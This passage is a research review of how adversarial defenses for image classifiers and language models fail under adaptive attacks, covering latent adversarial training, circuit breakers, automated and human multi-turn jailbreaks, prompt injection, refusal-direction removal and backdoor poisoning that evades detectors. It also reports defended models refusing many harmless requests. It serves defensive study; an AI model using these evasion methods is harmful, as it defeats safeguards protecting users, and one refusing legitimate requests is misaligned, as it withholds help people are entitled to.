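*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine learning conference whose developers had presented them as robust to an attacker with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. Working within each paper's own limits on the attacker, the researchers broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to 9 percent or less, and one partially, reducing it to 55 percent. The developers of one randomized defense had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but the researchers found a way to optimize over the randomness and reduced the defended network's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

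The paper lists signs that an attack is failing because the attack is weak rather than because the model is robust. An attack that doesn't use gradients may do better than one that does, or a single large step may do better than many small ones. Random guessing may find errors that the gradient search missed. An attack may also fail on some images even with no limit on how much it can change them, when it should succeed on all of them.

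Nicholas Carlini gave an extreme example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defended CIFAR-10 classifier, published at a top computer security conference, was 92 percent accurate on ordinary images. When Carlini ran the developers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100 percent because the attack was searching in the wrong direction. He reversed the direction by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

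Xie and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B show one of these signs. GCG and CodeAttack worked about equally well after ordinary refusal training. Against targeted LAT, GCG almost always failed, while CodeAttack, which uses no gradients, still worked about half the time. Masking could explain this, but the two attacks also produce very different kinds of text, and LAT may simply protect better against one kind. Either way, GCG's failure is clearly a poor measure of how this model would fare against the strongest text attacks.

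### Thirteen defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly every paper on a new defense included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented all of them. Most of the defended networks were no more robust than an undefended one.

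| Year of re-evaluation | Defenses tested | Broken | Defense papers with adaptive attacks at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 10 | Almost none |
| 2018 | 9 | 7 (one partially) | About a third |
| 2020 | 13 | 13 | Nearly all |

These totals don't measure how often a typical defense fails, because the researchers chose which ones to attack. But Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that withstood their attacks.

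The developers' adaptive attacks had failed for ordinary reasons. Many developers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Others had the attack maximize a quantity that didn't track success, so even finding the maximum could have failed to produce a successful attack. The attacks that worked were simpler than the developers' and used only well-known tools. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

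One technique in the study is a particular problem for defenses that monitor activations. The attacker alters an image until its activations at some layer match those of an ordinary image from another class, so a detector at that layer finds nothing unusual. CodeAttack may have a similar effect in text, since Chua and colleagues found that its prompts looked much like harmless ones on both of their directions.

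### A planted direction for attacks to follow

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, created a shared direction instead of looking for one. In their honeypot defense, they train a classifier so that adding a certain faint pattern $\Delta$ to any image produces a chosen label. An attacker who searches for a way to get that label should then run into this easy shortcut, and end up with an image that affects the network much as the pattern does. If $g(x)$ is the activation vector just before the output, the pattern's signature is the average over images that contain it:

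$$S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x+\Delta)\big]$$

The defense flags any image whose activations have a cosine similarity with $S_\Delta$ above a threshold.

With a pattern planted for every label, the detector caught at least 94 percent of images from six standard attacks on four datasets. It wrongly flagged 5 percent of ordinary images, and the planted patterns lowered the classifiers' accuracy by at most about one percentage point. In one attempt to get around their own defense, Shan and colleagues trained the pattern out of a copy of the network and computed adversarial images on the copy. At most 6.7 percent of those images fooled the protected network.

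They also proved that an image whose activations closely match the signature will very probably get the chosen label. They point out that they did not prove that every successful attack must match the signature.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, broke the basic version of the honeypot defense in two and a half hours with attacks that avoided the signature it looks for. The chance that the detector rated a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one fell from at least 0.97 under earlier attacks to 0.02. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of ordinary images, the detector caught none of the attacks. The defense also failed against an attacker who didn't know the signature, because the results of ordinary attacks reveal roughly what it is.

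Carlini's first attempt used the same objective as Shan and colleagues' own adaptive attack, and it brought the detector below chance. Carlini could not explain why their attack had failed. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence for a defense, even when the attack is well chosen.

Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random 5 percent of the neurons each time. On handwritten digits, this cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90 to about 40 percent. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues then broke a randomized version on CIFAR-10 in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). With the detector set to flag 5 percent of ordinary images, their attack succeeded every time, whereas the defense's developers had reported a 2 percent success rate. The attack still succeeded more than 90 percent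 of the time when the detector flagged half of all ordinary images. Bryniarski and colleagues also broke three other detectors, including one that trained a second classifier on hidden activations.

The signature could fit the standard attacks closely and still be avoidable. Suppose a network gives the attacker's label whenever its two activations add up to more than 8, and the planted pattern makes the first activation easy to raise. Standard attacks end up near (9, 2), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the signature (1, 0). Activations of (2, 7) also produce the label with a cosine of only 0.27, but attackers had no reason to aim for them before the defense existed.

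### Poisoned images that formed their own cluster

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds a few images with a trigger pattern and a false label to the training data, so that the trained network gives that label to any image that contains the trigger. Researchers noticed that, across many such attacks, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster in the network's latent space, although the attackers had not designed them to. Several defenses find this cluster, delete the images in it and retrain the network.

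In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found the separation in all six existing attacks they examined, then designed two new attacks to suppress it. The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each of four defenses removed.

| Defense | Six earlier attacks | New attack, blended trigger | New attack, patch trigger |
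|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 54–98% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

After SPECTRE cleaned the data and the researchers retrained the network, the new attacks succeeded 69.0 and 94.8 percent of the time. The earlier attacks had succeeded at most 7.7 percent of the time, so SPECTRE had looked close to a complete solution.

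Qi and colleagues suggest that a network learns a strong, separate signal for the trigger when doing so is the easiest way to fit the poisoned data. Their attacks changed the data so that the network had to combine the trigger with ordinary features of the image. If they are right, the cluster was a by-product of how earlier attackers prepared their data, and the backdoor could work without it.

The new blended attack, designed to evade the defenses, succeeded 76.5 percent of the time when no defense was used, compared with 89.0 percent for the older attack it was based on. The separation shrank but did not vanish, and the attacks became much easier to detect when the researchers used 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150.

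### What these failures mean for the refusal direction

Both defenses were based on a pattern that held across every attack their developers tested, and both failed once someone had a reason to break it. Similarly, most of the evidence for a shared refusal direction comes from jailbreaks whose inventors had no reason to avoid that direction.

The honeypot theorem is especially similar to the findings on refusal. Shan and colleagues proved that matching the signature is sufficient to fool the network, and Arditi and colleagues showed that removing the refusal direction is often sufficient to stop refusals. Neither result shows that an attack has to match the signature or remove the refusal direction to succeed.

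LAT has an important advantage over a honeypot, though. A honeypot leaves the classifier's original weaknesses in place and depends on recognizing attacks, so an attacker who avoids the signature defeats it. Against LAT, an attacker who gives up on suppressing the refusal signal must still find another way to make the model comply, and training may have made that harder. The backdoor attackers could also influence what the network learned, which someone typing prompts into a chatbot cannot do. These failures are therefore stronger evidence against inferring durability from a shared mechanism than against training on perturbed activations.

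### Why adversarial training lasted

The two defenses that survived the 2018 re-evaluation both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47 percent accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels, which was consistent with their claims. The other defense, a variant that needed less computation to train, kept only 15 percent accuracy at about half that limit, compared with more than 70 percent for Mądry and colleagues' method.

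Their method doesn't assume that attacks have anything in common, and its inner search is the same kind that a capable attacker would use.

The quality of that search matters a great deal. One of the broken defenses combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels, and its developers reported 80 percent accuracy under attack. A better attack reduced this to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The encoding had weakened the search used in training, so the network had never learned to resist strong perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several later combinations. R2D2 may be an example in language models, because it runs only a few GCG steps at a time. LAT's gradient search over activations should be less prone to it, and ReFAT doesn't search at all.

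However, "lasted" means only that the claimed accuracy held up. A standard CIFAR-10 network labels about 95 percent of ordinary images correctly, so 47 percent under attack is a large drop. A language model that gave harmful answers to half of harmful requests under attack would not count as durable by the definition used here.

Progress since then has been slow. In the talk, Carlini plotted the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. Accuracy rose steadily until 2020, at a rate that would have brought it to around 90 percent about four years later, but then it leveled off. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but adds that it scales poorly to large models and makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. Other methods can prove a classifier's robustness, but they require a lot of computation,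 and their guarantees typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

According to the same paper, adversarial training doesn't transfer across threat models. For example, a network trained against small changes to every pixel gains only limited protection against attacks bounded by a different measure of size. This is a serious problem for LAT, which trains against bounded shifts in activations but has to withstand attacks made through text.

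### Whether text is harder to defend

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models make these problems worse. They point out that there is no limit on text attacks, and that harm has no formal definition, whereas a wrong label is easy to recognize. They list latent adversarial training among the defenses whose security nobody can formally quantify, and note that the original evaluations of some of these defenses overestimated their robustness.

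Measurement is also less reliable. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a strong attack may fool both the judge and the target. A defense that filters answers much as the judge does will score nearly perfectly, even if both miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

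Rando and colleagues also report opposing views. Preventing jailbreaks could be conceptually simpler than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain behavior in every context, while a classifier has to label every image correctly. Several imperfect protections together might also be secure enough in practice. If so, LAT could be useful as one layer of a system even if it isn't durable alone.

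In the talk, Carlini acknowledged that text may be easier to defend because attackers have far fewer options. An image has around a million continuous values, while a prompt might have a thousand words, each from a limited vocabulary. Carlini worried more that nobody would know whether a defense had worked. Carlini could evaluate an image defense in two days but did not think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

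Low attack success is therefore weaker evidence for a text defense than for an image defense. With images, a failed gradient attack at least shows that the most obvious search doesn't work, provided the gradients aren't masked. GCG's failure against a language model shows much less, because GCG rarely finds prompts like the role-play or code that people use to jailbreak models.

### AI agents as attackers

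Adaptive attacks have been scarce partly because they take expert time. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether AI agents could do the work instead. They gave agents the paper and code for each of 75 image defenses and asked for adversarial images that would break it. Of the 75 defenses, 51 were implementations from real research projects, and 24 were simplified versions written as teaching exercises.

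An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises but only 13 percent of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21 percent of them and 54 percent of the exercises. Giving an agent the paper that described a successful attack did not help much, so at least part of the difficulty was working with messy research code.

The researchers identified 211 varied defenses with public code but could run only those from 46 papers. Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. Many published defenses have therefore probably never faced an independent attack.

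These results date from March 2025, and agents have become far better at programming since then, so 21 percent is best read as a minimum for what they can do now. Even that figure weakens the 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A defense that is unbroken only because experts were too busy to attack it will not stay unbroken for long once agents can do that work cheaply.

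## Automated adaptive attacks on language models defended in latent space

Researchers have designed far fewer attacks against specific language-model defenses than against image defenses, and hardly any of the language-model attacks target LAT. Their results depend heavily on what the attacker controls, which ranges from the model's weights to only the prompt text.

### Attackers who can edit weights or activations

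An attacker who has a model's weights can look for a new refusal direction after any defensive training. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that ReFAT and DeepRefusal don't solve this problem, because they leave harmful and harmless activations easy to tell apart. The attacker can then estimate a new direction from other prompts, another layer or another token position.

Their own method, INSEP, tries to leave the attacker nothing to estimate. If $p$ is a request's component along the refusal direction, training reduces the separability

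$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \text{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

Suppose the averages are 8 and 3 and both variances are 2, so $d = 25/4 = 6.25$. If training moves the averages to 5.5 and 5 and leaves the variances unchanged, $d$ falls to about 0.06. Other training terms keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so its refusals have to depend on something other than this signal. ReFAT has a similar aim, but it removes the signal only during training.

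Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses, including LAT, ReFAT and circuit breakers, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each defended model, the attacker used prompts the defender had never seen and chose the most damaging layer. INSEP had the best average composite score, but that score doesn't show how often each attack worked. Four of the five attacks edited the weights and the fifth prefilled the answer, so the comparison gives no evidence about ordinary jailbreak prompts.

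*Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) describes an attack that blends the activations of a harmful request with those of a harmless one. The researchers trained five models with a form of LAT that used such blends as perturbations, then recomputed the attack for each trained model. The attack succeeded less often, but they did not test whether the protection extended to GCG or other attacks on activations.

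### Attackers who control the input embeddings

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against an attacker who can feed a model any embedding vectors, and reported that the attack rarely succeeded. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted these results because in other fields an attack with no limit on its perturbations should always succeed. They made three simple changes to the attack, without tuning, and ran it on the models Zou and colleagues had released.

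| Attack on circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| As originally reported | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Different optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also judging 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The last change gives the attacker more chances. If each answer had an independent 20 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of 20 would be harmful about 99 percent of the time. Allowing these extra attempts is fair in this threat model, because someone who runs the model on their own hardware can generate as many answers as they like. The automated judge probably didn't inflate the results either. In the samples they checked, the researchers found one answer it had wrongly labeled harmful and three harmful ones it had missed.

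The same attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness isn't specific to this defense. Schwinn and Geisler add that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker can control a proprietary model's embeddings, and that this threat matters mostly for open-weight models. They recommend the attack as a sanity check on claims of high robustness.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that many different internal states can accompany harmful output, including in a model trained with latent adversarial training.

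### Text attacks that use the model's gradients

Standard GCG searches for text that makes the model start its answer with a fixed, agreeable phrase. This is a poor objective against circuit breakers, because a model can start agreeably and then become incoherent. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces it with an objective based on whether a judge rates the model's actual answers as harmful. The attacker still needs the model's gradients but changes only the prompt.

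Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, standard GCG almost always failed, while the version with the new objective often succeeded. The text that GCG can search therefore still contained successful jailbreaks, but GCG rarely found them with its standard objective. GCG's low success rates against LAT, which range from 0 to 9.1 percent for the released Llama-3-8B model, may be misleading because those tests also used the standard objective.

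### Twelve defenses against attackers limited to text

*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, is the broadest adaptive evaluation. In it, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model is processing for someone else.

All their attacks repeat a loop of proposing prompts, scoring the results, and using the best ones to improve the next proposals. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. One followed gradients, one trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, one used a genetic search in which a language model suggested the changes, and one relied on people. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, then checked by hand that the successful attacks hadn't merely exploited flaws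 in the automated scoring.

| Type of defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, above 80%; MELON, 95% |

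Most of these defenses had looked nearly perfect against fixed collections of known attacks. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent. The percentages aren't comparable across rows because the researchers followed each defense's own test procedure. The Data Sentinel figure, for instance, measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

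Only the results for circuit breakers and RPO, which adds optimized defensive text to the prompt, come from jailbreak tests. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke circuit breakers on every request. It learns from scores for the target model's behavior and doesn't need the model's gradients.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a large amount of computing power, which is a standard assumption in computer security. They wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard that would be, so the 100 percent result doesn't show how much computing power is needed to break circuit breakers.

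The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the humans because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. The contest produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, 123 on filters in their strictest setting and 69 on MELON. These attacks all involved prompt injection, so the contest is indirect evidence about jailbreaks, and it produced no figure for any latent-space defense.

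### Why circuit breakers are an imperfect guide to LAT

Circuit breakers are not LAT, because their training doesn't search for perturbations that would defeat the model. Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses trained on fixed or weak attacks, and conclude that such training fails once the attacker adapts. They make an exception for adversarial training that optimizes its perturbations inside the training loop, which they say has produced meaningful robustness.

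LAT meets this condition, but DeepRefusal doesn't because its direction is fixed. ReFAT partly meets it, since it updates its perturbation but doesn't search for the most damaging one.

An experiment in *MixAT* (2025) supports the distinction between fixed and updated attacks. MixAT is a defense that trains a model on persuasive rewordings of harmful requests and also perturbs their embeddings. On Llama-3-8B, at least one test attack succeeded on 25 percent of requests when the researchers updated the training attacks during training, and on 52.5 percent when they generated them all in advance on the original model.

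However, Nasr and colleagues' exception covers only the kinds of attack that the training loop searches. R2D2, for example, trains on requests followed by GCG strings. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that a prompt with a different structure succeeded on 90 percent of requests to R2D2, and on all of them after a random search improved the prompt. An earlier evaluation had found a success rate of 61 percent. The same prompt worked less well on Llama-2-Chat, so the attack exploited something particular to R2D2.

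Being in the exempt category is therefore a reason to expect LAT to resist some attacks better than circuit breakers do, but not to expect it to resist text attacks in general.

### The strongest text tests of LAT so far

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an automated, text-only attack designed to break LAT, ReFAT or any of their successors. Chen and colleagues relied on established attacks when they compared LAT, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and a newer method in October 2026.

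The closest substitute is to run many established attacks on the same model and count the model as broken on a request if any attack succeeds. *MixAT* does this with 40 harmful requests. Its attacks include PAP, which rewrites a request using common persuasion techniques, and TAP, which extends PAIR by exploring several lines of rewriting at once. The researchers trained one LAT model with the published code and tested it along with the one Sheshadri and colleagues had released.

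| Llama-3-8B | Original | Released LAT model | Retrained LAT model | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 25.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| PAP | 45.0% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 0% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| AutoDAN | 22.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 47.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 82.5% | 25.0% | 52.5% | 0% |
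| At least one of these | 90.0% | 40.0% | 67.5% | 25.0% |
| Answers harmless requests that sound harmful | 98.0% | 63.6% | 84.4% | 40.0% |

No single attack broke the released LAT model on more than 25 percent of requests, but an attacker who tried them all would succeed on 40 percent. The test used only 40 requests, so the 95 percent confidence interval for that figure runs from about 26 to 55 percent. The 40 percent figure understates what a capable attacker could do, because nobody designed any of the attacks with LAT in mind.

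The released model may be an unusually good example of LAT. The *MixAT* researchers couldn't reproduce its robustness on Llama-3-8B using the published code. When they trained two other models with LAT, at least one attack worked on 75 percent of requests for Qwen2.5-14B and 97.5 percent for Zephyr-7B. Another LAT setting lowered the Zephyr figure to 52.5 percent, but that model answered only 38.4 percent of the harmless requests that sound harmful, and its MMLU score fell from 56.2 to 22.9 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Coalson and Hong also couldn't reproduce ReFAT's published results, so independent evidence about both methods is limited.

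MixAT had lower attack success than LAT, but on Llama-3-8B it refused 60 percent of the harmless requests, compared with about 36 percent for the released LAT model (last row of the table). This result doesn't support, on that model, the MixAT paper's description of the method as the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness. By the definition of "durable" used here, the over-refusal matters as much as the lower attack success.

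In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used LAT and circuit breakers as baselines for CC-Delta, a defense that adjusts the features jailbreaks tend to change. It finds these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. Across 12 fixed jailbreaks, LAT reached a higher peak safety score than CC-Delta on three of four models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but CC-Delta reduced the model's usefulness less.

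Circuit breakers did badly in this comparison, mainly because their answers were rarely fluent. But Assogba and colleagues graded fluency on answers to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are designed to produce incoherent text. The result therefore doesn't show that circuit breakers damage ordinary conversations.

### An adaptive text attack on a related defense

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) comes closest to the missing test of latent adversarial training (LAT). Activation consistency training (ACT) trains a model to have the same activations just before its answer whether it receives a harmful request or a jailbroken version of that request. A model that refuses the plain request should then refuse the jailbreak too. ACT works in latent space, but it differs from LAT because it trains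 on actual jailbreak prompts and doesn't perturb activations.

For each defended model, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker from a 7-billion-parameter language model. The attacker could only send prompts, and it received the replies and a score for their harmfulness. It was trained on 15 harmful requests, using about 1,800 prompts in total. In the test, it had 40 attempts per request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

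| Model | No defense, adaptive attack | ACT, fixed jailbreaks | ACT, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 2.4% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 11.2% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 1.0% | 0% |

These are the best results for any latent-space defense against a text attacker trained to defeat it. The attacker was competent, as its high success rates without a defense show, and ACT reduced its success rate to almost zero on three of the five models.

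The test favored ACT in one respect, though, because the attacker started with attacks similar to those ACT had been trained to resist. ACT's training data came from PAIR, run in some cases with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the attacker was a similar Qwen model that started from PAIR-style examples.

The attacker's training method may also have limited it. For each practice request it made eight series of attempts, and gave series $i$ a reward $r_i$ equal to its best harmfulness score. Training then reinforced each series according to

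$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one series scores 0.8 and the other seven score 0, the successful one gets a value of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so the attacker becomes more likely to repeat what worked. If all eight score 0, none is better than average and the attacker learns nothing. A success rate of zero could mean either that no effective prompt was within reach or that the attacker never found a first partial success to learn from. Masked gradients created the same ambiguity for image defenses.

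ACT did much worse against adaptive prompt injection. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections in one benchmark succeeded 0.7 percent of the time, but an adaptive attacker with eight attempts succeeded on 59.3 percent of examples from that benchmark. On Gemma-4-E4B, the fixed injections succeeded 2 percent of the time, and the adaptive attacker succeeded nearly always.

The study also found that, after ACT, a single direction controlled refusal in Qwen3-8B, and subtracting enough of it made the model comply with most jailbreaks. Unexpectedly, the adaptive text attacker still never succeeded on that model. A defense that depends on one direction can therefore be easy to break by editing activations, yet resist a text attacker who can't find a prompt with the same effect. Against text attacks, spreading refusal over many directions may matter less than keeping the one direction active whatever the prompt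 looks like.

The defense lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 percentage points, though MMLU is a poor test of over-refusal. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the model's gradients might still get past it.

### Whether it is enough to raise the attacker's cost

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises the possibility that no training can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a defense could still be worth having because it makes attacks harder to carry out. Encryption, similarly, is secure in practice because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument in principle. They also concede that filters are useful in practice against unsophisticated attackers, although their own attacks got past every filter they tested.

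The strength of this argument depends on the size of the increase, which few studies measure. Shah and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Attacking 100 requests takes about 1,800 prompts for practice and at most 4,000 in the test, for a total of at most about 5,800. Dividing that total by the number of requests on which the attack succeeded gives the number of prompts used per success.

| Model | Prompts per success, no defense | Prompts per success, with ACT |
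|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 66 | 176 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58 | 414 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62 | 5,800 |

The same defense multiplied the number of prompts an attack needed by less than 3 on one model and by more than 90 on another. The real increase is probably larger, because an attacker would stop at the first success and so need fewer prompts on an undefended model. But a program can easily send even 5,800 prompts. The defense would seriously hinder an attacker only if the provider noticed the attempts and cut off access, which can't happen when the attacker runs the model privately.

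Repeating the same request is often a poor use of an attacker's attempts. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 plain harmful requests to several models and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. Going from 5 attempts to 80 raised success from 58 to 98 percent on Vicuna, an old and weakly protected model, but only from 16 to 27 percent on Llama-3 and from 7 to 11 percent on GPT-4o. If every request to Llama-3 had the same chance of success on each attempt, the 5-attempt rate implies that 80 attempts would have broken about 94 percent of them. The actual rate was much lower because some requests fail almost every time.

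Changing the method made a much bigger difference. Within 36 attempts, the best template for disguising requests succeeded on 98 percent of them with GPT-4o and 60 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker's main work is therefore finding a method that works, and once one person publishes it, others can reuse it with a few prompts. A defense that forces a separate search for every request would increase the effort for all attackers, whereas blocking known templates increases it only until someone finds a new one.

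Automation is also making jailbreaks easier to find. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to jailbreak GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Training raised its success rate from 37 to 84.5 percent when it could hold a conversation with the target, and from 29 to 69.5 percent when it could send only one message. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 91 percent in conversation. Models of this size are freely available, so an attacker no longer needs a large laboratory or much skill.

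Cost protects open-weight models even less, because removing the refusal direction takes only a few dollars of computing and LAT doesn't reliably prevent it. An attacker who has the weights can choose the cheapest attack, so making text attacks harder doesn't help much if editing the weights remains easy.

LAT is cheap for defenders to run. *MixAT* estimates that it costs about $7 for a model with 8 billion parameters and $11 for one with 14 billion. The larger drawback is over-refusal, which affects every user whether or not anyone attacks the model. The released LAT model refused about 36 percent of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 2 percent for the original model. Such requests are a small part of ordinary use, but they include legitimate questions about medicine, security and crime.

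A developer could instead combine several weaker protections. Luo and Han tested combinations of input filters, prompt changes and output filters, and found that well-chosen ones greatly reduced attack success with little loss of usefulness. They included no latent-space defense, so it is unclear how much LAT would add. That would depend largely on whether LAT stopped attacks that the filters miss, such as disguised requests.

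## Human red-teaming and deployed systems

Most automated attacks send a single message and follow a fixed search method, whereas people can hold a conversation and change their wording after a refusal. Companies therefore rely heavily on human red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. One group of experienced red-teamers jailbroke a model trained with LAT on three-quarters of the requests they tried. Commercial systems have had much more human testing, but they rely on other safeguards.

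### Human attacks over several turns

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The first used the targeted LAT of Sheshadri and colleagues, and the second used circuit breakers. The third used DERTA, which trains a model to refuse partway through an answer as well as at its start. The fourth was Cygnet, a closed model from Gray Swan AI that also uses a form of circuit breaking.

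The attackers had only a chat window. They could choose among three settings for how random the answers were, but they could not see token probabilities or write the start of an answer. Most had already tested at least three leading language models before release. At least six attackers worked on each defense.

For each of 240 harmful requests, one person had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer. If that person got only a partial answer, a second person started from scratch. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another person could try. At most three people worked on each request, for up to 90 minutes in total. An attack counted as successful only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o judged the answer harmful.

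| Defense | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human attackers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Targeted LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The success rate of human attacks on LAT is probably an underestimate, because GPT-4o rejected about 11 percent of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved. Without that filter, the rate would have been about 85 percent.

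Automated tests were poor predictors of how well the defenses would resist human attackers. Circuit breakers and LAT scored nearly the same in automated tests, but people broke LAT far more often. People also broke Cygnet more often than they broke circuit breakers, although Cygnet's developers had reported a success rate of zero for several automated text attacks. In the developers' tests, an attack that controlled the input embeddings succeeded 7.9 percent of the time.

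The study doesn't show how much LAT helped, because the red-teamers did not attack the original Llama 3 model for comparison. One red-teamer found the LAT model only slightly harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, while others called it one of the hardest they had faced. Successful attacks on LAT took the longest on average, but that average leaves out failed attempts, and nobody could spend more than 30 minutes on an attempt.

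Some red-teamers also complained about over-refusal. Once the LAT model had refused something harmful, it sometimes refused harmless questions too, and it was hard to get it to answer again. One red-teamer said they would not want to use any of the defended models because all of them were too cautious.

About 92 percent of the successful attacks on these requests took more than one turn. But the researchers never limited people to a single message, so human skill, extra attempts and the choice of settings could also explain part of the gap between people and programs. Human attackers also did better than automated search in Nasr and colleagues' prompt-injection contest.

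Li and colleagues found a similar gap with RMU, a method meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge by altering its activations. Red-teamers with no technical training in biosecurity spent 240 hours trying to recover answers to 43 biosecurity questions. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

### Why a conversation may escape the training

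Li and colleagues suggest that developers trained these defenses without multi-turn attackers in mind. Refusal training mostly uses short exchanges with the whole harmful request in a single message. In one of the red-teamers' tactics, each message seems harmless by itself, but together the messages make a harmful request.

Suppose a model refuses when the evidence of harm in the latest message exceeds 5. A user could split a request that scores 9 into three messages that score 3 each, and the model would answer all of them. A rule that added up the evidence over the whole conversation would catch the request. But the two rules always give the same result in training on single messages, so that training doesn't favor the better one.

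LAT doesn't remove this ambiguity. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed activations only at the prompt's token positions, and each prompt was a single request. A conversation also includes earlier questions and the model's own helpful answers. The attention components draw on all of that text, so the resulting activations may differ from any that training produced.

Whether this counts against a shared direction depends on what the conversation does to the refusal signal.

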